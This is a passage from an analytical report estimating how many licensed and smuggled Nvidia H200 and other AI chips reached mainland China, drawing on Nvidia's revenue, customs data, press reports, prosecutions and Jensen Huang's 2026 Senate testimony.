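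The same uncertainty affects the tariff. A 25% duty on the October quarter's chips would be $600 million if charged on the full sale price, but only about $150 million if charged on Nvidia's approximate cost. Likewise, a tariff payment of $300 million could mean sales of $1.2 billion if the declared value equalled the sale price, or $4.8 billion if it equalled Nvidia's cost. At $27,000 each, that is between 44,000 and 178,000 chips.

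Tariff receipts would still be useful evidence if the government reported them separately for these chips. Importers declare special tariffs under additional codes in Chapter 99 of the US tariff schedule, so customs can tell the duty on an H200 from the duty on other computer parts. The receipts will follow the chip trade with China more closely the more chips for American use the tariff exempts. A total for all customs duties would not help, because it includes many billions of dollars from other goods.

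Nvidia's profit margins don't show how much it paid either. Since Nvidia bore the tariff itself, a $600 million payment would have lowered its gross margin by about half a percentage point in the October quarter. Its gross margin fell from 75.0% to 74.8%, but changes in the prices and costs of its other products could easily have caused that or hidden a larger effect.

Re-exports look more promising. American trade statistics count re-exports, which are foreign goods that leave the country in much the same condition as they arrived, separately from exports of domestic goods. Testing an H200 doesn't change it, so licensed chips should count as re-exports to Hong Kong or mainland China. Far fewer other AI chips are mixed in with them, because the US government bars most advanced chips from going there. Exporters also generally declare the selling price, so the values should be closer to Nvidia's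 revenue.

Sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter would add an average of about $800 million a month to re-exports under the relevant codes. If Nvidia's account is right, H200s would be absent from these re-exports until at least mid-May, scarce until late July, much more common from August to October and gone after the halt. A rise and fall on those dates would be better evidence than a high total in one month, which could come from some other product.

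Where customs data include both the value and the number of items, the average price per item could help separate H200s from cheaper goods. Many ordinary processors sell for tens or hundreds of dollars, so even a modest number of $27,000 chips would raise the average sharply. The method works less well if exporters ship boards or servers, because one item may then contain eight H200s.

Nvidia's figures and the customs figures would differ somewhat even if both were accurate. Nvidia's October quarter ran from 27 July to 25 October, while trade statistics cover calendar months. A chip might enter the United States in July, pass its test in August and reach the customer in September. Nvidia may also have imported and tested H200s that it never shipped, which customs would record entering but not leaving. The American statistics normally appear about five weeks after the month ends, so the figures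 for December, the first full month after Kress's announcement, should be published in early February 2027.

The re-export figures may also include AMD chips. BIS had approved at least 300,000 of them by 11 May, and the same rule requires them to pass through the United States. If AMD shipped some in the same months, the figures would overstate Nvidia's sales unless the two companies' chips had clearly different unit values.

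Chinese import statistics would be even harder to match with the American ones. Chinese customs records imports by country of origin, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. A chip that the United States recorded as a re-export to Hong Kong could therefore appear in mainland customs data months later as an import from Taiwan. A chip that stayed in Hong Kong would never appear in the mainland figures.

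## How many licensed chips are in mainland China, and do the counts agree?

By early November 2026, about 20,000 to 60,000 licensed H200s had probably reached mainland China. That estimate is based on a few unnamed sources, but it fits Nvidia's reported sales. Reuters reported that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, but that is about five times as many chips as Nvidia's licensed sales can account for.

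### What reporters heard about deliveries

On 18 August 2026, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, citing two people familiar with the matter. A few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to the summary in Deccan Chronicle. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* called the deliveries the first meaningful movement of the chips into the mainland since Trump approved their export.

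The 20,000 chips would have cost about $540 million at $27,000 each, which is consistent with Nvidia's disclosures for either the July or the October quarter. The deliveries also fit Kessler's description of exports as "trivial" in mid-July, since most of the chips could have arrived after he spoke.

Three people told Reuters that China had let in some H200s in recent months, according to a 6 November story carried by AsiaOne. Only one of them gave a quantity, saying that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

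The Financial Times named ByteDance and Tencent. Reuters' source did not name the "several" companies, but they probably include those two, so adding the two reports' figures would count their chips twice. Reuters' source also said the companies had "obtained" the chips, which could include some they owned but had not yet brought into the mainland.

It is suspicious that several companies share the same round figure of 10,000 chips. That may be the size of the batch Beijing allowed each company, in which case some could have received fewer by the time the sources spoke. Neither report covers installation. Ten thousand H200s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers and draw up to 7 megawatts, excluding cooling, so a company might need some time to start using them all.

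Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they didn't say how many. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) cites a university procurement result of 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000. The listing doesn't show how the cards entered China or whether they had an American licence. A chip could be both licensed and smuggled if Washington had approved its export but it evaded Chinese customs.

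### The report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The November story's main claim was that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters the figure, which no one had reported before. The Hong Kong government, Nvidia, two Chinese ministries and four Chinese technology companies did not respond to requests for comment.

The story doesn't identify who owned the chips, when they arrived or whether they had left the United States under licence. Some later articles were more definite. Prior (2026), in *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ*, described the chips as "cleared by Washington" but gave no evidence. The $5.4 billion in the headline is an arithmetic mistake. Prior multiplied $27,000 per chip by an estimated Chinese demand of two million chips, which comes to $54 billion. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would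 cost $16.2 billion.

Later reports that repeated the figure do not corroborate it. EconoTimes and Prior relayed it in mid-November without adding a source. On 18 November, Reuters repeated it unchanged in its story about Nvidia's halt, which AsiaOne carried. This suggests that Reuters still believed its sources, but not that anyone else had checked them. Reuters also reported the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in that story, without mentioning that the two figures are hard to reconcile.

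### Comparing the counts

| What someone counted | H200s | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips approved by BIS | 272,000–579,868 | 11 May | Licence records |
| Chips Nvidia held, built largely for China | about 500,000 | August | Press report |
| Licensed chips Nvidia sold | 89,000–122,000 | 25 October | Nvidia's revenue, at $27,000 a chip |
| Chips in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Early November | Two unnamed people |
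| Chips obtained by large internet companies | about 10,000 each | August and November | Two unnamed people, then one |

The Hong Kong stock and the mainland deliveries together come to at least 620,000 H200s, which is more than BIS had licensed Nvidia to sell by 11 May. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by then, but no more than 579,868 of them were Nvidia's, even if all the chips of unknown make are included.

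BIS seems to have approved more sales after 11 May, and may have raised the limit for each buyer, so a stock of 600,000 chips is possible under the licences. But to reach that number Nvidia would have had to ship most of the chips they allowed, and by late August it had shipped only a fraction.

The timing is also tight. Kessler's testimony of 14 July covered both Hong Kong and the mainland, so nearly all of the 600,000 chips would have had to arrive in the 115 days before Reuters published its story, or about 5,200 a day. Nvidia could probably ship that many, since it sells far more hardware worldwide, but the chips would also have had to go through the United States for inspection.

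The biggest problem with the reported count is that Nvidia's revenue is too low to match it. At $27,000 a chip, its licensed sales up to 25 October amount to at most 122,000 H200s. About 500,000 to 570,000 of the 620,000 to 660,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong and the mainland therefore have no matching sale. Sales in the 12 days between the end of Nvidia's quarter and the Reuters story would explain little of the gap, since Nvidia would have sold only about 12,000 more chips at the October quarter's average pace.

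By contrast, Nvidia's sales are consistent with the reported deliveries. If 20,000 to 60,000 of the chips it sold had entered the mainland, another 29,000 to 102,000 would have remained outside. Beijing was telling buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, so a stock of that size there would not be surprising.

### Where could half a million extra chips have come from?

A lower price can't explain the gap. For $3.3 billion to cover 620,000 chips, Nvidia would have had to sell them for about $5,300 each, a fifth of the roughly $27,000 that Chinese companies had agreed to pay. If an H200 costs Nvidia about $6,750, an estimate based on its average margin, Nvidia would have lost money on every chip even before paying the tariff. Those sales would also have cut Nvidia's gross margin in the October quarter by about two percentage points, but it reported a fall of only 0.2 points. There is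 also no sign of a glut, since a university that bought two cards paid more than twice the agreed price for each.

A better explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. Under American accounting rules, a company books revenue when the customer gains control of the goods, which can be long after they leave the factory. If a contract let the buyer refuse the chips until Beijing approved the import, Nvidia could have shipped them to Hong Kong and still counted them as its own inventory.

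The August report in Tom's Hardware gives this some support. It said Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, which is close to the number of chips with no matching sale. The match is not exact, because Nvidia probably sold some of those chips before the October quarter ended. But if Reuters' sources were describing all the H200s made for China, including those Nvidia had not yet sold, their figure would be about the right size.

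The difficulty is that Tom's Hardware didn't say where the chips were. American export controls cover Hong Kong too, so Nvidia would have needed licences to store chips there, and it would also have had to pay the 25% tariff. For 500,000 chips, the tariff would be about $840 million if customs charged it on Nvidia's approximate cost, or $3.4 billion on the sale price.

That would have been a strange risk. Nvidia could sell H200s to customers in other countries, and chips kept in Taiwan would have been free of the tariff and easier to redirect. Once the chips were in Hong Kong, Nvidia would have depended on Beijing to complete the sale. The company more plausibly did this with tens of thousands of chips than with half a million.

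Other sellers could account for part of the gap. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners were dealing with Chinese H200 customers in August, according to Tom's Hardware, and a server maker might buy chips from Nvidia and export finished servers under a licence. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion in "licensed" China sales included only sales made directly to Chinese buyers, it would omit those chips and be too low. But Kress described the figure as licensed products sold to China, which most investors would take to include servers that Nvidia knew were going there.

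Chips exported without any licence are a less likely source for so large a stock. By Huang's figures, half a million would be an eighth of the Hopper chips Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. Smugglers would also have had little reason to gather the chips in one city and wait for import approval from Beijing. Some unlicensed chips may well have been in Hong Kong, since Reuters' sources described shipments through intermediaries, but they called those shipments "small".

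The figure could also be wrong. Two people might have confused the number of chips stored in Hong Kong with the number that companies had ordered, Washington had approved or Nvidia had built. These are all counts of H200s for China, and all are in the hundreds of thousands. The figure could also be off by a factor of ten, because Chinese speakers count large numbers in units of ten thousand, so 600,000 is "60 ten-thousands" and 60,000 is "6 ten-thousands". A Hong Kong stock of 60,000 would fit Nvidia's sales very well. But this is speculation, and Reuters has had several chances to correct the number.

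The most plausible of these explanations is that the 600,000 includes several hundred thousand H200s that Nvidia built for China but had not sold, and that many of them were outside Hong Kong. If so, Reuters' sources were wrong about the location but right that a very large stock existed. The unsold chips may instead have been in Hong Kong, or the 600,000 may include licensed exports by other companies. There isn't enough evidence to usefully estimate the probability of each explanation.

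| Explanation | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sold the chips very cheaply | None | Agreed prices, Nvidia's margin | No |
| Nvidia had shipped the chips but not booked the sales | Report of 500,000 chips held by Nvidia | Tariff cost, need for licences | Yes |
| Other companies exported them under licence | Partners were dealing with Chinese buyers | Kress's description of the sales | Yes, for part of the stock |
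| Smugglers brought them in | Reports of indirect shipments | Size of the stock, wait for Beijing's approval | Only for a small part |
| The sources had the wrong number or place | Conflict with reported sales | Reuters repeated the figure | Yes |

A BIS table of H200 exports by licence, compiled from the filings companies make when goods leave the United States, would be the best document for deciding between the counts. If it showed 600,000 H200s shipped to Hong Kong by early November, the stock was real and Nvidia or another exporter had yet to report most of the sales. If it showed about 100,000, the rest of the stock either lacked licences or was not there. An update to the May BIS summary that gave the quantities shipped would probably be enough.

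Nvidia's full quarterly report for October is the next source to check, but it can only test whether Nvidia still owned the chips. Half a million unsold H200s would add about $3.4 billion to its inventory at cost, and more if Nvidia had paid duty on them. If buyers had paid in advance, the chips would also raise its deferred revenue, which is money received for goods it has not yet counted as delivered. Neither figure would show where the chips were, but Hong Kong's import declarations could, at least for goods that the importer described correctly.

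### A range for the mainland

None of this uncertainty has much effect on the mainland total, because the stockpile consists of chips that had not entered.

| | H200s in the mainland | H100-equivalents | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,000 | 20,000 | Only ByteDance and Tencent received chips, about 10,000 each |
| High | 60,000 | 60,000 | "Several" means six companies, each with about 10,000 in the mainland |
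| Ceiling from Nvidia's sales | 122,000 | 122,000 | Every licensed chip sold by 25 October had entered, at $27,000 each |

The low end includes only deliveries to companies that the reports named. It is probably too low for November, because Reuters' source spoke of several companies and the Financial Times had expected a few more to receive chips. Two companies plus "a few" would be about five companies, or 50,000 chips. The low end could still be right if the other companies had bought chips but were keeping them in Hong Kong.

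The high end is more of a judgement. "Several" could mean seven or eight, and a company might have received a second batch that the source didn't know about. But Washington had approved only about ten buyers by May, and one of those, the carmaker BYD, was allowed just 4,000 chips. Six large internet companies would already be most of the obvious candidates.

The ceiling is more reliable because it is based on Nvidia's accounts, but it depends on the assumed price per chip. At $22,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would be about 150,000 chips. The count would reach that ceiling only if every chip Nvidia sold under licence had entered the mainland, despite the reported order to keep most of them out. The true ceiling is higher if Nvidia's figure excludes other companies' sales under licence.

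At the pace of legal H20 sales before the April 2025 ban, Nvidia would have delivered 20,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents in about two to ten weeks. That range is also small next to China's existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that there were more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide and that China had about 10% of them, which implies a Chinese stock of at least 1.5 million. Licensed H200s in the mainland would then be no more than 4% of that stock. Adding the 600,000 chips from Hong Kong would raise the estimate of China's computing power by up to 40%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one counts chips that have been sold, stored or imported.

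### One decision in Beijing

A licensed chip in Hong Kong has already passed every American check. The company named in the licence should not need a new one to move the chip to its own data centre on the mainland, because the US already treats Hong Kong as part of China. BIS could try to amend or revoke the licence, but American officials can't stop a shipment on its way to Shenzhen, so in practice Beijing could decide on its own when the chips enter.

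Moving all 600,000 chips would not take long. Even if they were already in eight-chip servers, the 75,000 servers would weigh roughly 130 kilograms each and fill about a thousand lorries carrying ten tonnes apiece. Electricity would be a bigger constraint. The chips alone would draw up to 420 megawatts, so companies would probably need months to put them all into service unless they already had data centres ready. A large import would therefore raise the number of chips in the mainland well before it raised the computing power in use.

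Nvidia's sales figures would show such a change late, if at all. If the buyers already owned the chips, Nvidia would have no new sale to report. If Nvidia still owned them, it would book the revenue when the buyers took control, but its next results are not due until late February 2027. An import that Beijing approved at the start of December might not appear in them for nearly three months.

Chinese customs data would probably reveal a very large import sooner. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would add about $16 billion to imports under a few product codes, which would be hard to miss even though those codes cover many other goods. A batch of 10,000 would add only $270 million and could easily go unnoticed. Mainland prices might change even sooner. A sudden fall from October's high asking prices would suggest that buyers expected many more chips. But EconoTimes notes that the server price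 reported in October was a quote, not a confirmed sale, so prices are only a rough guide.

Whether Beijing will release the stock is less clear. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, told Prior that the delay suggests China does not see short-term advantages as decisive and is confident it can replace American chips in the medium term. If so, Beijing may keep admitting the chips in small batches. The Information's July report of a limit below 200,000 also suggests this.

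Officials could still change their minds if Chinese factories fell behind schedule or a leading developer ran short of computing power. Even if Hong Kong held only the 29,000 to 102,000 chips that Nvidia's sales can account for, rather than 600,000, importing them all would bring the mainland total to between 89,000 and 122,000, at least one and a half times the high estimate for early November. Nvidia's halt on new shipments would not prevent these imports.

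## How well can smuggled chips be counted?

By the end of 2025, before any licensed H200 had reached mainland China, smugglers had probably brought in several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is eleven times the high estimate for licensed H200s in the mainland in early November 2026. Researchers infer the size of this trade from the part that journalists and prosecutors found, and they can only guess what share of the total that was.

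### How two guesses produce a wide range

The earlier estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Their main model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers in China openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips, and had verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150, and that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. For a full year, that gives:

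- Both inputs at the low end: 38 × 17 × 12 ≈ 7,800 chips
- Both in the middle: 75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips
- Both at the high end: 150 × 1,000 × 12 = 1.8 million chips

The middle values are geometric means, so each is larger than the low end by the same factor as it is smaller than the high end. The range between the first and last results overstates the uncertainty, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. Grunewald and Fist therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and records the result.

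A simpler calculation nearly reproduces the CNAS model's range, which Epoch AI gives as 17,000 to 772,000 chips. It multiplies the number of sellers by the sales per seller, treating the first as a 90% range and the second as a 95% range, as Epoch AI does, and assuming that both follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of multiples). The 90% range for the total is then about 19,000 to 740,000 chips, so these two inputs explain nearly all of the model's range. The model also includes a second route, through cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, but gives it only a 20% chance of having operated alongside the first.

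Most of the uncertainty comes from how many chips each seller sells. If researchers knew there were exactly 75 sellers, the estimate would still range from about 21,000 to 650,000 chips. If they instead knew that each seller sold 130 chips a month, the range would narrow to 59,000 to 234,000.

The figure of 130 is also the weakest part of the estimate. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested average sales of about 200 chips a year per seller, or 17 a month, which they used as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000 chips. They chose a higher figure because reporters had found single orders of 2,400 and 4,800 chips and had probably missed some large operations. Their reasoning is sound, but it means that nobody observed most of the 140,000 chips.

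Online listings give some support to the larger number. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips on offer. Some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, so the listings are better evidence of an active market than of its size.

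### The estimates of 2026

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling into China for 2024 and 2025 in two ways. One estimate starts with chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, and the other starts with sales inside China.

The first method starts with a list of public allegations covering about 157,000 chips. Many were Blackwells, which Epoch AI counts as roughly two and a half H100s each, so the list comes to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations about servers made by the American company Supermicro and chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for 89% of that total. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro chips had reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed ones. It then allowed for inaccurate reports and undetected smuggling.

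Taking the midpoint for both large cases and all of the smaller ones leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reports is 80%, which reduces this to 153,000. The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light:

| Share detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The full simulation gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone is enough to produce nearly the whole range. Epoch AI chose a median detection rate of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The analogy is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI chips. Epoch AI also gave two different upper limits for the rate, 80% in its main text and 60% in a footnote.

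The second method gave a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It uses the CNAS approach of multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, extends it through 2025, and adds chips that buyers obtained without resellers. Combining the two methods gave the final estimate of 660,000.

ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure and projected it into 2025. Epoch AI estimates a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Because all three estimates rely at least partly on CNAS's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the CNAS assumption about sales per seller is wrong, ChinaTalk's estimate and half of Epoch AI's are wrong in the same direction.

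Customs data provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, they would contain about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents.

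Smuggled chips could appear in Chinese customs records because the trade broke American law, but selling the chips inside China was legal. Until the customs crackdown of October 2025, a Chinese importer who paid the duty had little reason to hide them.

Smuggling may not explain the whole gap. China, which records goods by origin, could count a Malaysian-made server sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia could count it as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Still, the gap is evidence of a large trade, and it doesn't depend on guesses about sellers or detection rates.

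In the Financial Times article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, Wu and Olcott (2025) used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to find that at least $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. Epoch AI converts that to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

| Source | Period | Central figure | Range | Main basis |
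|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 17,000–772,000 | Sellers × sales per seller |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | CNAS figure, projected forward |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | Allegations and resale market |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | None given | Gap between customs records |
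| Wu and Olcott | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | None given | Contracts, filings and interviews |

Evidence that emerged after Epoch AI's April estimate could raise or lower it. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the company's 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Removing Megaspeed from the simplified calculation above would cut the total from 610,000 to about 430,000.

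Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That is more than the total number of chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many of them were also among Megaspeed's purchases, so adding the 240,000 to those purchases could count some chips twice.

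### What prosecutors have charged

Court cases are the strongest evidence that smuggling occurred, but they cover only a small part of the estimated total. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counted four federal cases since 2025 that followed a similar route, using shell companies and false paperwork. Three of the cases that prosecutors have brought show how much the quantities vary.

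| Case | Shipments | Public charge | Delay | Quantity or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | October 2024–January 2025 | November 2025 | 10–13 months | 400 A100s |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | October 2024–May 2025 | December 2025 | 7–14 months | At least $160 million, including attempts |
| Supermicro servers, New York | April–May 2025 | March 2026 | 10–11 months | $510 million, within $2.5 billion of sales |

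In the Florida case, prosecutors charged four people over the export of 400 A100s, an older chip, and over further attempts that the authorities stopped. Epoch AI counts the 400 chips as equal to 126 H100s in computing power.

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, the same day that President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export H100s and H200s. The scheme's headline value of $160 million includes attempted exports, and Epoch AI used the plea agreement to put the number of chips that reached China at 1,776. Dividing $160 million by $27,000 a chip would give about 5,900, more than three times as many.

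The Supermicro case is far larger, and its chips are harder to count. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company and others over servers sold to a Southeast Asian customer. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges $2.5 billion of sales but explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. At the average price per chip in Epoch AI's list, those amounts equal about 80,000 and 16,000 chips.

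The true number is probably well above 16,000 if the charges are accurate. Prosecutors alleged that the customer could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Grunewald adds that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand, where the customer was reportedly based, has only a few hundred in total. The charges are still allegations, and even if the customer could not use the servers, that does not show where each one went.

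Investigations can stay out of public view longer than these delays suggest. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. The US publicly confirmed the investigation in November 2026, but Jensen Huang testified that he had known of a government investigation in 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

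Other countries are also bringing cases. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported in November 2026 that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 servers. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

Seizures are smaller still. Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The Associated Press's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another interception in October. Together, the two shipments are worth less than 1% of the Malaysian trade gap that Juniewicz found, although the periods differ. More seizures could mean more smuggling or better inspections, so they are a poor guide to whether smuggling is growing.

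### What prices can reveal

The asking price in mainland China for an eight-chip H200 server roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, to more than 6 million yuan. The person who gave Reuters that figure also said servers with Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, according to AsiaOne.

The H200 price could have tripled because fewer chips were getting into China. Chinese customs had tightened its checks, Malaysia had begun requiring permits, and American prosecutors had disrupted at least one large supplier. Another possible cause is that Chinese companies wanted far more computing power. If demand grew fast enough, smugglers could have brought in 50% more chips than the year before and still charged three times as much.

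The mark-up over the legal price is more useful than the price itself because it excludes price changes that affect buyers everywhere. According to Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips in China cost little more in 2024 than legal ones in the United States. Epoch AI put resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The October 2026 quote comes to more than $100,000 per chip, roughly three to four times what Chinese companies had agreed to pay Nvidia, depending on how much of the price covers the rest of the server.

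The growing mark-up is good evidence of scarcity and suggests that supply has fallen further behind demand, but estimating a number of chips from it would require knowing how many buyers would drop out at each price. The latest figure is also a single asking price from one source. In the same month, a university notice listed individual H200 cards at about 437,000 yuan each, over 40% less than the server price per chip.

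### Purchase notices and other traces

Chinese universities often publish the results of their equipment tenders. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* reports that a notice of 21 October named Northwestern Polytechnical University as the buyer of two H200 cards. The notice identified the winning supplier but did not confirm delivery. A supplier can win a tender before it has the goods and may later fail to obtain them. Even if the cards arrived, they could have come from a licensed buyer's stock or from a smuggler.

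C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched for such records systematically (C4ADS 2026). It found that universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 suspicious shipments to Hong Kong and China, worth $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025.

C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents named. That seems right, since many buyers don't publish their purchases and a notice can describe a server without naming its chips. The records are much better for identifying buyers than for estimating volume. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026), for example, uses purchase records to link restricted chips to universities on an American blacklist.

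Some newer evidence shows that Chinese developers use restricted chips, but not how many they have. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found signs of Blackwell hardware in Chinese models. A developer could produce such a model on chips rented legally abroad, so this does not establish that any chip entered China. Financing documents can be more specific about location. According to filings that Grunewald describes, the AI developer Moonshot rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

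### What Nvidia's chief executive now accepts

Nvidia long maintained that it had no evidence that its chips were being diverted to China. Huang said so in May 2025, and the company held to that position when the Financial Times reported the $1 billion trade two months later.

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Justice Department had announced the guilty pleas in Operation Gatekeeper almost a year earlier.

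Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of misleading the public. Huang replied that his earlier statements were not a lie and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His answer addresses one customer, while Nvidia's earlier denials covered smuggling in general.

NPR reported that Huang learned of the government's investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, but according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he said he first became aware in 2025 that the company might be diverting chips. Both could be true if he did not take the investigation seriously at first. He said Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, and it stopped selling to the company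 in June 2025.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia hardware after the cut-off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The imports show how little control a chipmaker may have once other companies build and sell the servers, though they don't show that chips went on to China.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) defended the company more narrowly, writing that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or was planning to. That could be true even if Nvidia had sold chips to smugglers because it asked too few questions about its customers. Grunewald and Fist had argued in 2025 that this is a real possibility because American law imposes criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which gives companies an incentive to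 learn as little as possible about where their chips end up. Nvidia's lack of evidence of smuggling is therefore not strong evidence that smuggling was rare.

Huang's written statement gives no quantity, so the testimony does not help much with the count. The statement does mention Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology intended to help detect smuggling by identifying where chips are. If Nvidia published regular totals from it, outsiders would at least know how many chips the company could locate. But a chip it could not locate might be in China or switched off in a warehouse.

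### Do legal sales replace smuggling or hide it?

A Chinese company that can buy an H200 from Nvidia for $27,000 has little reason to pay a smuggler more than $100,000, so large enough legal sales should take customers away from smugglers. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington first promised to lift its ban on the H20, although it is unclear what happened after Beijing discouraged companies from buying it.

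So far, too few licensed H200s have arrived to test the idea properly. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have entered the mainland, which is small compared with even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. Prices also rose sharply as the first ones arrived, so those deliveries did not satisfy demand. Published estimates of smuggled volume stop at the end of 2025, so it is impossible to compare volumes before and after licensed sales began.

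The H200 is also an imperfect substitute for what smugglers sell. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the US government does not license for China. In October 2026, a Blackwell server in China cost more than three times as much as an H200 server. If both held eight chips, the Blackwell server had roughly two and a half times the computing speed, so its buyers were paying a premium for something that licensed H200s don't offer.

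Legal sales make smuggled chips harder to identify. Until 2026, an H200 in mainland China was strong evidence that someone had broken American export rules, because the US government had never licensed one for sale there. Now it may have arrived legally. If the mainland had 40,000 licensed H200s and 20,000 smuggled ones, a chip chosen at random would probably be legal, but with 200,000 smuggled ones it would probably be illegal. None of the smuggling estimates gives a separate figure for H200s, so the presence of one in China is now little evidence of whether it was smuggled.

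Licensed sales also make researchers' methods less reliable. A seller in Shenzhen who offers H200s may be reselling licensed stock, but a model that multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller would count every chip as smuggled. Resale without American permission would still break the rules, but it would not add to the number of chips in China. Adding the model's total to licensed imports would therefore count the resold chips twice.

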